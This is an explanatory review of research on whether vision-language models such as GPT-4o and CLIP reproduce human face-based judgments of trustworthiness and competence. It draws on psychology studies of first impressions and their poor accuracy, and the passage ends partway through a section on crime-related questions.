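# Do multimodal models infer moral character from how a depicted person looks?

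## How people judge character from faces, and how models read images

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs and read documents, and they can also ask about the character of a person in a portrait. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o two computer-generated faces and asked which person was more trustworthy. The model mostly chose the face that human raters would have chosen, even though the pictures contained no information about either person's behavior.

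Physiognomy is the old name for reading character from the face. *The functional basis of face evaluation* (Oosterhof and Todorov, 2008) traces the belief to ancient Greece, Rome and China. It peaked in the 19th century, when Cesare Lombroso, the founder of criminal anthropology, taught that each type of criminal had a typical face. He claimed that thieves had small wandering eyes and sloping foreheads, and he testified as an expert at several criminal trials. Scientists have since discarded the doctrine, but it resurfaces now and then, as in retracted machine-learning work on detecting criminals from photographs.

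People still have the habit behind the doctrine. They judge strangers from appearance alone, quickly and without trying to, and psychologists call the result a first impression. Models learn from text and pictures that people with this habit produced, so this section starts with the human findings.

### First impressions and their two dimensions

People form a first impression of a face in about a tenth of a second. Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First impressions*, ran five experiments, one each on attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness, and varied how long participants saw an unfamiliar face. Judgements after 100 milliseconds correlated highly with judgements made with no time limit, and a longer look did not significantly raise the correlation for any trait. When exposure increased from 100 to 500 milliseconds, judgements became more negative, and people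 made them faster and with more confidence. Exposures longer than 500 milliseconds increased confidence for some traits but changed little else.

When people judge character from faces, their ratings vary mostly along a few dimensions. Oosterhof and Todorov asked 55 people to describe emotionally neutral faces in their own words and got more than 1,100 descriptions. Fourteen traits covered 68% of them. The researchers added dominance to the list, had 327 participants rate the faces, and dropped two traits on which raters hardly agreed. They then ran a principal components analysis, which reduces many overlapping measurements to the few dimensions that capture most of the variation. One dimension accounted for 63.3% of the variation in the average ratings and a second for another 18.3%.

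The larger axis is valence, or how good or bad the overall impression is. All the favourable traits lay towards one end and all the unfavourable traits towards the other. Ratings of trustworthiness correlated with this axis at 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match), even when the researchers calculated the axis without them, so psychologists often use trustworthiness as a stand-in for valence. The smaller axis is dominance, and ratings of dominance correlated with it at 0.87. Many other impressions combine the two. Threat is the clearest example, since people rated more threatening faces as less trustworthy (a correlation of −0.65) and more dominant (0.68).

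How universal this scheme appears depends partly on the statistical method. *To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?* (2021), a replication with 11,570 participants in 41 countries, recovered the same two axes across regions when the analysis forced them to be independent of each other, but found much less generality when they were allowed to correlate. Trustworthiness and dominance are therefore a good working description, but probably not a fixed feature of human perception everywhere.

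Research on how people judge others in general, not only from faces, uses a similar pair of terms, warmth and competence. Warmth is whether someone means well, and competence is whether they can act on their intentions. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* treats these as equivalent to trustworthiness, the perceived intention to help or harm, and dominance, the perceived capability to do it. Warmth matches trustworthiness closely, but competence matches dominance less well, because the dominance that people read from faces has a lot to do with physical strength, which need not make someone competent. Lehr and colleagues accordingly used separate sets of faces for trustworthiness and competence. Honesty, trustworthiness and aggression are moral traits because they bear on how a person treats others, while competence, wealth and style are not, so a model could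 judge competence from a face without judging anyone's morals.

### Why a neutral face can look kind or hostile

Oosterhof and Todorov exaggerated faces far beyond the normal range along the trustworthiness dimension and asked 19 people which expression, if any, each face showed. People called faces in the middle neutral, those at the far untrustworthy end angry, and those towards the trustworthy end happy, although the researchers had derived the dimension from faces with no expression. Moving faces up the dominance dimension instead made them look masculine and mature, while moving them down made them look feminine and baby-faced.

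Psychologists call the first effect emotion overgeneralisation. People respond to a permanent feature as if it were a passing expression. Someone with low-set eyebrows, for example, looks as if they are frowning slightly, so viewers judge them to be bad-tempered. Albohn and Adams (2021), in *The Expressive Triad*, summarise experiments that altered one feature at a time. Lowering the eyebrows on an expressionless face made people see more anger and dominance, and raising them made people see more fear and submissiveness. Faces looked angry when the distance between eyes and mouth was short and sad when it was long. An upturned mouth helps a neutral face look trustworthy, according to the summary in *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases*.

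Albohn and Adams also tested the idea with a program trained to recognise expressions from the structure, colour and texture of several thousand faces, which it did with nearly 90% accuracy. They ran it on neutral photographs of 93 men and 90 women. It measured a stronger resemblance to anger in the men's faces than in the women's, and this resemblance accounted for about a sixth of the gap between men and women in how dominant people rated them. When the researchers altered faces to carry the cues the program relied on, people's impressions shifted in similar ways. A program with no social experience can therefore pick up the cues behind a first impression, provided it has been trained to recognise anger and fear.

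Whether a face looks trustworthy depends on the viewer's own associations as well as on the face's resemblance to an expression. *Racial Prejudice Affects Representations of Facial Trustworthiness* reconstructed what a trustworthy face looked like to each of several hundred American participants. The more anti-Black prejudice participants showed, or the less contact they had with other groups, the more they associated typically White features with trustworthiness and typically Black features with its absence.

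### How researchers build a morphed face

To test how people or models form an impression from a face, researchers need faces that differ in that impression and little else. Photographs of real people differ in many ways at once, so researchers usually use morphed faces. These are computer-generated faces that they shift in measured steps towards features that people rate higher or lower on a trait.

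Oosterhof and Todorov began with three-dimensional laser scans of faces, each stored as a mesh of points. A principal components analysis compressed the shape of a face into 50 numbers, so that every face became a point in a 50-dimensional space. The researchers generated 300 random neutral faces in that space, and 29 people rated them for trustworthiness and 25 for dominance. From the average ratings they computed the direction in the space along which perceived trustworthiness changes most. If *x* is any face and *v* is that direction, the morph is

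*x* + *k* × *v*

where *k* is the size of the step, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much faces ordinarily vary). A negative *k* gives a less trustworthy-looking version of the same face and a positive *k* a more trustworthy-looking one. To check the method, the researchers made seven versions of new faces, from −4.5 to +4.5. The ratings of 17 fresh judges followed the predicted order, although people told faces apart more finely at the untrustworthy end.

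The number attached to a morph predicts how trustworthy people will judge the face to be. People will tend to distrust a face at −3, but it doesn't belong to a real person whose honesty anyone could check. Morphs that are far apart on the scale also differ slightly in expression, because the scale runs from anger-like to happy-like. A system that merely preferred the more smiling of two faces would therefore score well on a test of trustworthiness judgements, and a separate experiment would be needed to tell whether it was judging trustworthiness or just favouring smiles.

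### Agreement and accuracy

Psychologists often write that people agree on who looks trustworthy, which is true of average ratings but less so of individual ones. In Oosterhof and Todorov's data, the traits they kept scored above 0.90 on a standard index of consistency that runs up to 1, but the index describes a group's pooled ratings, and pooling averages out personal differences. *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, a review, attributes around half of the variation in facial impressions to differences between individual observers, their "private taste". *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* warns that looking only at averages can mislead researchers when those differences are large. The average of a few dozen raters is therefore stable, but any two of them may well disagree about a given face, and a model that reproduces the average will fully match few individuals.

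Studies find either a weak link or none between how trustworthy people look and how trustworthy they are. The most favourable summary is *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022), which pooled earlier studies in two meta-analyses. Across faces, perceived and actual trustworthiness correlated at 0.14. Across perceivers, people judged somewhat better than chance, with an effect of 0.27. This second effect was larger for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for honesty, criminality, agreeableness or returning money in an economic game. Most of the studies came from Western countries.

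A correlation of 0.14 means that looks account for about 2% (0.14 squared) of the variation in how trustworthy people are. If apparent and actual trustworthiness both follow a bell curve, the more trustworthy-looking of two random people is the more trustworthy one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Foo and colleagues judge accuracy at this level "unlikely to be of practical utility".

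Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, found that students' judgments of strangers from photographs were unrelated to how the strangers actually behaved. In one study 131 students decided whether to trust the strangers, and in another 266 students predicted how trustworthy the strangers would be. The researchers paid participants according to how well they did, which gave them a reason to try. Cropping the photographs to the face made no difference, and neither did the stranger's gender.

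Even a small real correlation between facial appearance and character would not vindicate physiognomy, because the way others treat people with certain faces could produce the correlation. Slepian and Ames (2016) propose that people whom others have treated as untrustworthy all their lives may come to expect this and act accordingly. A model that also treated them as untrustworthy because of their faces would then help create the pattern that seemed to justify its judgment. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the correlation itself may be close to zero.

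### A consequence: faces and death sentences

The starkest evidence that people act on inaccurate impressions of faces comes from Florida, which publishes photographs of its prison inmates. *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes* (Wilson and Rule, 2015) compared 742 men convicted of murder, half sentenced to death and half to life in prison. The Association for Psychological Science describes the procedure in *The Trustworthiness of an Inmate's Face May Seal His Fate*. The researchers matched 371 men on death row, 226 white and 145 black, by age and race with men serving life for first-degree murder. They converted the photographs to greyscale, and 208 American adults rated the faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 8 without knowing that the men were prisoners. Men whose faces looked less trustworthy were more likely to have been sentenced to death, even after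 the researchers allowed for attractiveness, facial maturity and face width.

Worse criminals might look worse, so Wilson and Rule repeated the exercise with men who had been convicted and later exonerated. They found the same pattern, but in a tiny sample of 37 men, 20 of whom had once been sentenced to death, according to Stephen Macknik's Scientific American article *Convicts with Untrustworthy, Aggressive Faces more Likely to Get Death Penalty*. Macknik also notes that the Florida photographs were taken after sentencing, so life on death row could have changed the faces.

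Later work has cast doubt on the finding. Kramer and Gardner (2019), in *Facial trustworthiness and criminal sentencing*, tried to replicate it using the original photographs, several photographs of each man, and a larger sample of men. They found little support each time. They also found that the choice of photograph significantly affected how people judged the man in it, which is a problem for any study that relies on one picture per person.

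Hong, Chua and Freeman (2023), in *Reducing Facial Stereotype Bias in Consequential Social Judgments*, did find the link, but they used 400 of Wilson and Rule's own photographs of white men, so their result is not an independent confirmation. The link was also small. The odds that a man was on death row were only 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in a rater's trustworthiness score. In a sample split evenly between the two sentences, that moves the probability from 50% to about 48.5%. Single ratings are noisy, so the 6% figure probably understates the link that ratings averaged over many people would show. The link disappeared among participants who had first studied 20 other faces, mostly paired with behaviour that contradicted their looks, such as a trustworthy-looking man who took a bribe.

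These studies leave open whether how trustworthy a face looks affects real sentencing, but the laboratory evidence is firmer. In a follow-up, *Hypothetical Sentencing Decisions are Associated with Actual Capital Punishment Outcomes*, Wilson and Rule (2016) showed participants photographs of people who were not criminals and presented them as murderers. Participants drew on how trustworthy the faces looked when they chose a hypothetical sentence.

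### How a vision-language model turns a picture into text

A typical vision-language model has three parts. The first, an image encoder, cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. The encoder is a neural network whose many layers mix information between patches, so the numbers for one patch come to reflect its surroundings. For example, the numbers for a patch containing a dark curve can come to represent an eyebrow that sits low over an eye. Developers often train the encoder beforehand to match each picture in a huge collection to its own caption.

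The connector, usually a much smaller network, converts the encoder's numbers into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture as several hundred extra "words" in the same sequence as the user's question.

The language model then produces the answer. Developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text from everything before it. Given the picture and a question about which of two people is more trustworthy, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Designs vary, and some developers train all the parts together from the start. The makers of the largest commercial models publish few details, but none of the usual designs includes a component that measures honesty. If "the second person" is the likelier answer, that is because the system has learned to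 associate the numbers representing the second face more closely with language about trustworthy people.

After this training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on example questions with good answers, and then on comparisons, in which people or other models pick the better of two replies and the training makes such replies more likely. Developers also use this stage to teach manners and limits, so a model may learn to give a neutral answer ("a photograph cannot show that") or to refuse. Lehr and colleagues note that this further training gave them good reason to expect GPT-4o to answer neutrally or refuse when they asked it about faces. But training a model on its replies does not necessarily erase the association between low brows and menace that it learned in earlier stages, and that association can still affect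 its answer to a question the developers did not foresee.

### Three meanings of "infer"

To say that a model "infers character" from a face can mean three quite different things.

A model that **predicts an impression** estimates what people would say about a face, for example that most viewers would find this man untrustworthy. Such an estimate can be correct, and researchers can check it against ratings. In *The Effectiveness of Multi-Label Classification and Multi-Output Regression in Social Trait Recognition*, Farlessyost, Grant and colleagues (2021) built such a system before vision-language models were common. They trained a small neural network on about 1,100 photographs that people had rated from 1 to 7 for trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness. It sorted new photographs into high and low with more than 60% accuracy on each trait. They call the task "social trait recognition",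 a name that can mislead because the network learned to recognise other people's opinions rather than the traits themselves.

A model **attributes a trait** when it asserts that the person has it, for example that a man is untrustworthy. That claim has to be judged against the man's conduct, so the accuracy studies apply in full. A model that predicts people's impressions almost perfectly would still be wrong nearly half the time about which of two strangers is more honest.

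**Acting on a trait.** The model does something that would make sense only if the person had the trait, though it may never describe the person's character. It recommends one applicant over another, casts the man in the photograph as the thief in a story, or speaks rudely when a user asks it to play someone with that face.

Experiments often fail to separate the first two. Many use a forced choice, a question that allows only the listed answers and has no option for "cannot tell". A reply of "B" could report what most people would think or assert something about B. The question's wording does not fully settle which, because people slide between "looks honest" and "is honest" without noticing. Action is easier to identify, but we cannot infer it from what a model says about faces in general. People, at least, do not always act on what they know about faces. Hong, Chua and Freeman cite earlier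 experiments in which participants learned that appearance does not predict trustworthiness but continued to rely on it just as much.

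## Face stereotypes in CLIP and where they come from

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known system for matching pictures with captions. Given a picture and several phrases, it computes how well each phrase fits. People have used it to search image collections, sort photographs and steer image generators. Many later vision-language models took their image encoder from CLIP or trained one in a similar way, so if CLIP links certain faces with words about character, those models may have started out with the same link.

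### How CLIP learns to match faces with words

CLIP pairs an image encoder, which here sums up a whole picture in one list of several hundred numbers, with a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Researchers call such a list an embedding, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. Training pushes the arrow for a picture and the arrow for its caption towards the same direction. The usual measure of how well two arrows *a* and *b* line up is their cosine similarity:

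cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and |*a*| is the length of the arrow *a*. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

During training, CLIP receives a batch of pictures with their captions and computes the cosine similarity between every picture and every caption in the batch. For picture *i*, it then converts these similarities into a probability of picking the right caption:

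*p*ᵢ = exp(cos(imageᵢ, captionᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(imageᵢ, captionⱼ) / τ)

The sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a small number that controls how sharply the probability responds to differences in similarity. Training adjusts both encoders to raise this probability for every picture and the equivalent probability for every caption. The method is called contrastive because a caption has to fit its own picture better than it fits the others.

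CLIP can learn a face stereotype from captions even if none of them labels a face as trustworthy. A caption such as "our trusted family doctor" strengthens the association between the word "trusted" and whatever the photograph shows, which may include a smile. Small effects like this can add up over millions of photographs.

To read off the stereotype, researchers compare a face with two opposite phrases:

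score = cos(face, "someone who is trustworthy") − cos(face, "someone who is untrustworthy")

Suppose, in an invented example with only two dimensions, that the trustworthy phrase has the embedding (4, 3) and the untrustworthy phrase (0, 5). A face at (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.96 to the first and 0.80 to the second, so it scores +0.16. A face at (5, 12) has similarities of 0.86 and 0.92, so it scores −0.06. The model associates the first face more strongly with trustworthiness. Real differences are usually much smaller, and researchers mostly look at how the scores rank a large set of faces.

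### Which impressions CLIP models reproduce

In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to 43 CLIP models. Nine came from OpenAI, five had extra training on faces, and 29 were from a series that other researchers built to study the effects of scale. The faces came from One Million Impressions, a set of 1,004 realistic computer-generated portraits. At least 30 people had rated each portrait on each of 34 attributes, from hair colour to smugness, by moving a slider between two opposites.

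The researchers used every model to score every portrait on the same attributes. They avoided negated phrases, using "shy" rather than "not outgoing" as the opposite of "outgoing", because CLIP handles negation badly. Captions rarely mention what is absent, so "a photo with no apples" may match a picture of apples. They then computed the rank correlation between each model's scores and the average human ratings, which is 1 if both put the faces in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

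The more the raters agreed about an attribute, the more closely the models matched them. Across the 34 attributes, the correlation between rater agreement and model-human similarity was between 0.72 and 0.76 in the three families of models. In a regression on 27 models from the scaling series, rater agreement was by far the best predictor of similarity, followed by dataset size. The number of parameters and the amount of training made no detectable difference. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that a CLIP model learns a facial stereotype to the extent that society shares it.

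That is plausible, but at least two other things could contribute to the pattern. When raters disagree, their average is noisier, which limits how strongly any model's judgments can correlate with it. People also agree most about visible traits, such as happiness, gender and age, which captions often mention. A comparison across 34 attributes can't easily separate widely shared stereotypes from plainly visible attributes.

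The effect of dataset size is more informative, because it compares models on the same attribute. The scaling series included nine models at each of three sizes: 80 million, 407 million and 2.32 billion pairs of images and captions. These are the average correlations with human ratings for some of the attributes:

| Attribute | 80 million | 407 million | 2.32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
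| Cute | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Liberal | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Models trained on even the smallest dataset learned human impressions of happiness, while only those trained on the largest learned impressions of trustworthiness. Wolfe and colleagues infer that impressions of traits that can't be seen in a face emerge only in models with the most training data. Their results support this for trustworthiness but not for unobservable traits in general. Smartness is also unobservable, yet the models had learned that impression by the middle dataset size and did not improve with more data. For perceived sexuality, their other main example, the match with human raters rose gradually with dataset size, from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.49. For political leaning, the match was weakest in the models with the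 most data.

The trustworthiness effect is also modest. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in how people rank the faces, although the best single model had a correlation of 0.59. The effect for dominance, the second main dimension of human face judgments, was barely detectable.

More data also made the relationships between traits closer to those in human ratings, though not identical. Raters tended to find the same faces trustworthy and cute, whereas in one widely used CLIP model trustworthiness was associated with looking smart and happy. Wolfe and colleagues then tested three image generators that use CLIP to interpret text. They asked each for portraits at both ends of every attribute and sorted the results with a classifier built from the human ratings. For one generator, SDXL-Turbo, the classifier scored 0.98 out of 1 on attractiveness but only 0.12 on trustworthiness,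 the lowest of all the attributes. So a stereotype measurable in CLIP doesn't necessarily carry over into a system built on it.

The human ratings have limits too. Most of the raters were White Americans, and the researchers note that wording the phrases differently might change the results.

### What moves the score

We can't tell which features a model responds to from a correlation across the One Million Impressions portraits. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic faces that differ in one respect at a time. Its 18,000 images start from 100 faces, each in six versions (Asian, Black or White, and woman or man). Each version has 30 variants that change age, smile, lighting or head position in steps.

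The researchers took their trait words from two psychological theories, one of them the warmth and competence scheme. Instead of comparing opposite phrases, they subtracted a neutral baseline:

Δ = cos(face, "a photo of a friendly person") − cos(face, "a photo of a person")

The baseline was necessary because even the neutral phrase matched the Asian women best and the Black men worst. Without the subtraction, such a gap could be mistaken for a difference in perceived friendliness.

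Hausladen and colleagues then drew random pairs of images that differed in a single attribute and measured how much the score changed. Swapping one individual for another of the same race and gender changed it most. Smiling changed it more than age did. The effects of lighting and age did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.06). They report this as equal influence, but a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality. Overall, expression, lighting and pose caused about as much variation as race, gender and age.

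Smiling and lighting had different effects, however. As a face went from a frown to a smile, it generally became more similar to positive words and less similar to negative ones, much as it would for a human viewer. When the lighting changed, the face's similarity to positive words and its similarity to negative words rose or fell together (a correlation of 0.93), and a change of pose had a similar effect (0.79). Hausladen and colleagues suggest that these changes make a face easier or harder to read without making it look better or worse.

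The effect of a smile also depended on the person's race and gender. Frowning Black women had the lowest scores of any group on seven of the eight scales, but smiling Black women had the highest scores on competence. A broader smile increased the similarity to words for dishonesty and coldness for Asian and Black women but reduced it for men.

When Hausladen and colleagues repeated the age analysis on two collections of ordinary photographs, the patterns they had found for Black women were no longer clear. Smiles and lighting also vary in such photographs, and researchers who ignore this can miss a bias or mistake the effect of a smile for an effect of age or gender. The team tested only one version of CLIP, so the ranking of attributes may not hold for other versions.

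### What newer probing adds

The models in both of these studies are several generations old. Roygaga and Bharati (2026), in *Understanding Human-Like Biases in VLMs via Subjective Face Analytics*, tested six CLIP-type models on three sets of rated faces. Two of the models are more recent designs that arrange concepts in a hierarchy. The researchers took two faces at a time and checked whether the model's similarity scores ranked them in the same order as people did. Guessing would be right about half the time.

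With the plain phrase "a photo of a trustworthy face", agreement ranged from 33% to 58% across the 18 combinations of model and face set and averaged about 49%, which is no better than chance. The models did better on attractiveness and, in most cases, on happiness. One likely reason these results differ from those of Wolfe and colleagues is that a single phrase leaves in the kind of baseline gap that Hausladen and colleagues had to subtract. Another is that the trustworthiness effect was weak or absent in 2024 in all but the models with the most data.

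Roygaga and Bharati then had a multimodal language model look at each face and write five captions about how the trait showed in it. With these captions, agreement on trustworthiness rose to between 57% and 79%. They present this as evidence that richer context brings the embeddings closer to human impressions. But the model that wrote the captions had seen the face and could have described its own impression. Some of the improvement probably comes from that model, which would make the result more informative about multimodal language models than about CLIP.

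Researchers can also study a model with a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict a property from the network's internal numbers. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) used probes on Qwen3-VL, a recent vision-language model, to predict how people rate the beauty of pictures. For most attributes, the probes predicted ratings better from the layers that process language than from the image encoder. The study did not test judgments of character, but its results suggest that testing the encoder alone can miss much of what a current model represents about subjective judgments.

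Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021) showed in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* that probes need careful interpretation. They fitted probes to two networks trained without captions, one to recognise individual faces and the other to recognise objects. After training on ratings of 183 photographs, the probes predicted other people's ratings of other faces with average correlations of 0.55 for the face network and 0.43 for the object network. Predictions from simple measurements such as eye size and nose width had an average correlation of 0.38.

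Neither network had ever encountered the words "looks dishonest", so neither could have learned to associate them with a certain face. The networks' numbers captured the shape of the face, and the probe learned the stereotype from the ratings. The probe's predictions also weren't specific to the trait it was trained on. On one set of faces, the trustworthiness probe was better at predicting how feminine or how criminal people found a face than how trustworthy they found it. A plain CLIP score is in one way stronger evidence than a probe, because it isn't fitted to human ratings, so any match with them must come from the model's own link between face and word.

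### Where the link comes from

A model could have learned this link from captioned pictures, from text alone, or from faces that psychologists had already labelled. These explanations make different predictions, but current evidence tests only some of them.

If stereotypes come from captions, they should appear in a model trained on no other text, and they should match how words and faces are paired in the training data. CLIP meets the first condition, because OpenAI trained its text encoder from scratch on captions. The jump in the trustworthiness stereotype with the largest dataset also fits this explanation, because captions seldom call anyone trustworthy and a model would need a great many of them to learn the association.

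The best evidence for the second condition comes from Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used software to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, the middle-sized dataset in the scaling series. Among images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset, people who looked Black 51% more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often. People who looked White and people who looked East Asian each appeared 22% less often.

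Girrbach and colleagues also counted how often each of more than 2,000 words for social roles and types appeared with pictures of women and of men. These counts predicted 60–70% of the variation in how strongly CLIP associated the words with one gender. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because there were too few examples. Nobody has done such a count for facial features and words like "honest", so the argument for moral traits rests on analogy with gender.

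Lehr and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o prefers the faces people prefer, think text is the more likely source. Faces influence what people write about others, and literature often links looks to character, as when Shakespeare's Caesar distrusts Cassius for his "lean and hungry look". Language models do learn something about impressions from text, since *Artificial Impressions* (2025) found that probes could extract judgments of warmth and competence from the internal activations of language models that processed only written messages.

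A model can't learn to connect pixels to words from text alone, but the visual part of the connection could be as ordinary as knowing what a frown looks like. The model could learn that from captions, learn from books that frowning men are dangerous, and combine the two. If so, a text-only model should make the same judgments from a written description of a face, and the effect should be weaker for differences in face shape that people have no words for.

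*When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) tried to separate the two influences in cases where vision-language models wrongly say that an object has a certain colour or is made of a certain material. It compared the answer a model leans towards without a real image with the contribution of the picture, and found that the picture explained individual mistakes better. But the study notes that this doesn't show where the model learned to read the picture that way, because the visual and language parts train together. The same limit applies to faces. When a model is asked one question and chooses between two faces, its choice must depend on a difference between the pictures, but the meaning it attaches to that difference could still come from books.

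The explanation based on labelled faces is the most awkward for psychologists, because it would mean that models learned the bias from research on it. A model that had simply memorised the labels should do well on published test faces and badly on new ones, and should separate similar faces as easily as very different ones. Lehr and colleagues found evidence against this in GPT-4o, which could not identify the source of their faces and chose less consistently when two faces were more alike. Its judgements of which monkeys looked nice even matched people's.

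These results are evidence against memorisation, but they less clearly rule out labelled faces as a source. Keles and colleagues needed only 183 rated photographs to predict ratings of new faces fairly well, so a model could in principle learn a general pattern from a small labelled set. This seems unlikely to matter much in practice, because such sets are a tiny part of a large model's training data and nothing would give them extra weight. A model may also have learned from an image without being able to name its source. Lehr and colleagues accept that they can't rule out this account.

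CLIP, then, very probably learned its face stereotypes from captions. Models that also train on large amounts of text most likely learned them from both captions and text, in unknown proportions. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their captions include words about character. If the model trained without those words still showed the stereotype, text would be enough to produce it. Developers of the largest models rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders would have to run this experiment on smaller models.

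### From a similarity score to an answer

CLIP computes a score for any face paired with any phrase, including "a photo of a murderer", and has no way to decline. We therefore can't infer from a high score whether a conversational model would make the judgment or refuse.

CLIP learns which words tend to accompany which pictures, so its score is closest to a prediction of the impression a picture gives, not a claim about the person. A chatbot built on the same encoder may or may not express that association in its answers. In *Artificial Impressions*, the best probes recovered judgments of warmth and competence more accurately than direct questions to the same models did, so what a model says can differ from what it represents internally.

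The size of a score is also a poor guide to its consequences. A tiny but consistent difference between two faces could decide every trial if a model must choose between otherwise identical applicants, but it might have no effect if the model also has their references and work history.

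## Choosing the more trustworthy of two faces

A chatbot, unlike CLIP, can decline to judge a face. To test whether GPT-4o would, Lehr and colleagues showed it two faces at a time and asked which person was more trustworthy, more competent or more likely to be a serial killer. They later asked three newer models some of the same questions. Over 13 experiments, they collected nearly 8,000 answers. All four models chose a face instead of refusing, usually the one that human ratings predict.

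### How the experiments worked

The researchers used faces that other psychologists had morphed in measured steps along a scale built from human ratings. One set varied in how trustworthy people find the face, and another in how competent. For each trait, the researchers made three pairs from each of ten base faces, with the two versions 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart on the scale. This gave 30 pairs per trait, and the two faces in a pair always looked like variants of one person.

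In the main experiments, GPT-4o judged each pair 20 times. It had to pick the more trustworthy person in ten trials and the more untrustworthy one in the other ten, and each face came first in half of the trials. This counterbalancing guards against biases unrelated to the faces. For example, a model that always picked the first picture would score exactly 50%.

The score is the share of trials in which the model picked the "expected" face, meaning the one higher on the scale when the question asks for the trustworthy person and the lower one when it asks for the untrustworthy person. The researchers used a binomial test to calculate how often coin tosses would stray at least as far from 50%. In 200 tosses, one expects 100 heads, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. When the faces were 4 standard deviations apart on the scale, GPT-4o picked the more trustworthy-looking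 face in 136 of 200 trials. That is 36 more than expected by chance, about five times the standard deviation for coin tosses, and would almost never happen by luck. For the closest pairs, it made 106 expected choices, and coin tosses would stray at least that far from 100 about 44% of the time.

The test treats all 200 answers as independent, but they concern only ten pairs, and a model that has picked a face once will tend to pick it again. The tiny probabilities in the results therefore overstate how certain it is that new faces would give the same outcome. This hardly matters for the pairs with the widest gap in trustworthiness. GPT-4o missed in only 6 of 200 trials, so it must have favoured the expected face in every one of the ten pairs, even if all six misses fell in the same pair. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, all ten would go the same way only about once in 500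 times.

### What GPT-4o chose

| Question put to GPT-4o | All pairs | 6 SD apart | 4 SD apart | 2 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy or untrustworthy | 72.67% | 97.00% | 68.00% | 53.00% |
| Related traits (e.g. sincere, selfish) | 73.33% | 91.39% | 71.67% | 56.94% |
| Serial killer, trafficker or fraudster | 68.70% | 91.11% | 62.22% | 52.78% |
| Competent or incompetent | 87.83% | 98.00% | 95.50% | 70.00% |
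| Related traits (e.g. smart, lazy) | 74.63% | 85.56% | 81.39% | 56.94% |
| Whom to hire or invest with | 75.19% | 89.44% | 87.78% | 48.33% |

The first three rows use the trustworthiness faces and the last three use the competence faces. GPT-4o's choices followed the human scale on both traits, more closely on competence, and became less consistent as the faces grew more alike. People also find similar faces harder to tell apart.

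The overall figure of 72.67% for trustworthiness is an average over three gaps that the researchers picked, and a different mix would have given a different average. If real faces follow a bell curve along the scale, about 84% of random pairs differ by less than 2 standard deviations. Only about one pair in 200 differs by 4 or more, and one in 45,000 by 6 or more. So for most pairs of real people with neutral faces in similar photographs, GPT-4o's choice of the more trustworthy one would be close to a guess if it depended only on this scale. Ordinary photographs also differ in expression, lighting and much else, and those differences could move the choice further from chance.

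The related traits in the second row were warm, helpful, sincere, selfish, hypocritical and aggressive. GPT-4o was about as consistent on these as on trustworthiness. Lehr and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned a general link between facial structure and character. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o connects pleasant-looking faces with any favourable word. People do something similar. In *Inferring Character From Faces*, Cogsdill, Todorov and colleagues (2014) asked adults which of two faces was "nice" or "mean" when the faces had been built to differ in competence. The adults picked the competent-looking one as nice 76% of the time. Lehr and colleagues could have tested whether GPT-4o distinguishes the two kinds of trait by asking about honesty with the competence faces and about intelligence with the trustworthiness faces, but they asked only about competence traits with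 the former and trustworthiness traits with the latter.

Across the four experiments on traits, GPT-4o also made the expected choice more often when the trait was favourable (about 80% of the time) than when it was unfavourable (72%). The two kinds of question are opposites, so a model with a fixed ranking of the two faces should score the same on both. Lehr and colleagues compare the gap to human politeness, because people also voice good opinions of others more readily than bad ones. A slight tendency to pick the nicer-looking face whatever the question would produce the same gap, since it would raise the score on "which is more sincere?" and lower it on "which is more selfish?".

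### Crimes, jobs and investments

For the crime questions, GPT-4o had to choose which of the two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking, or to defraud the public with a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking person in 68.70% of trials, slightly less often than it had called that person untrustworthy. For the pairs that differed most in apparent trustworthiness, the figure was 91%.

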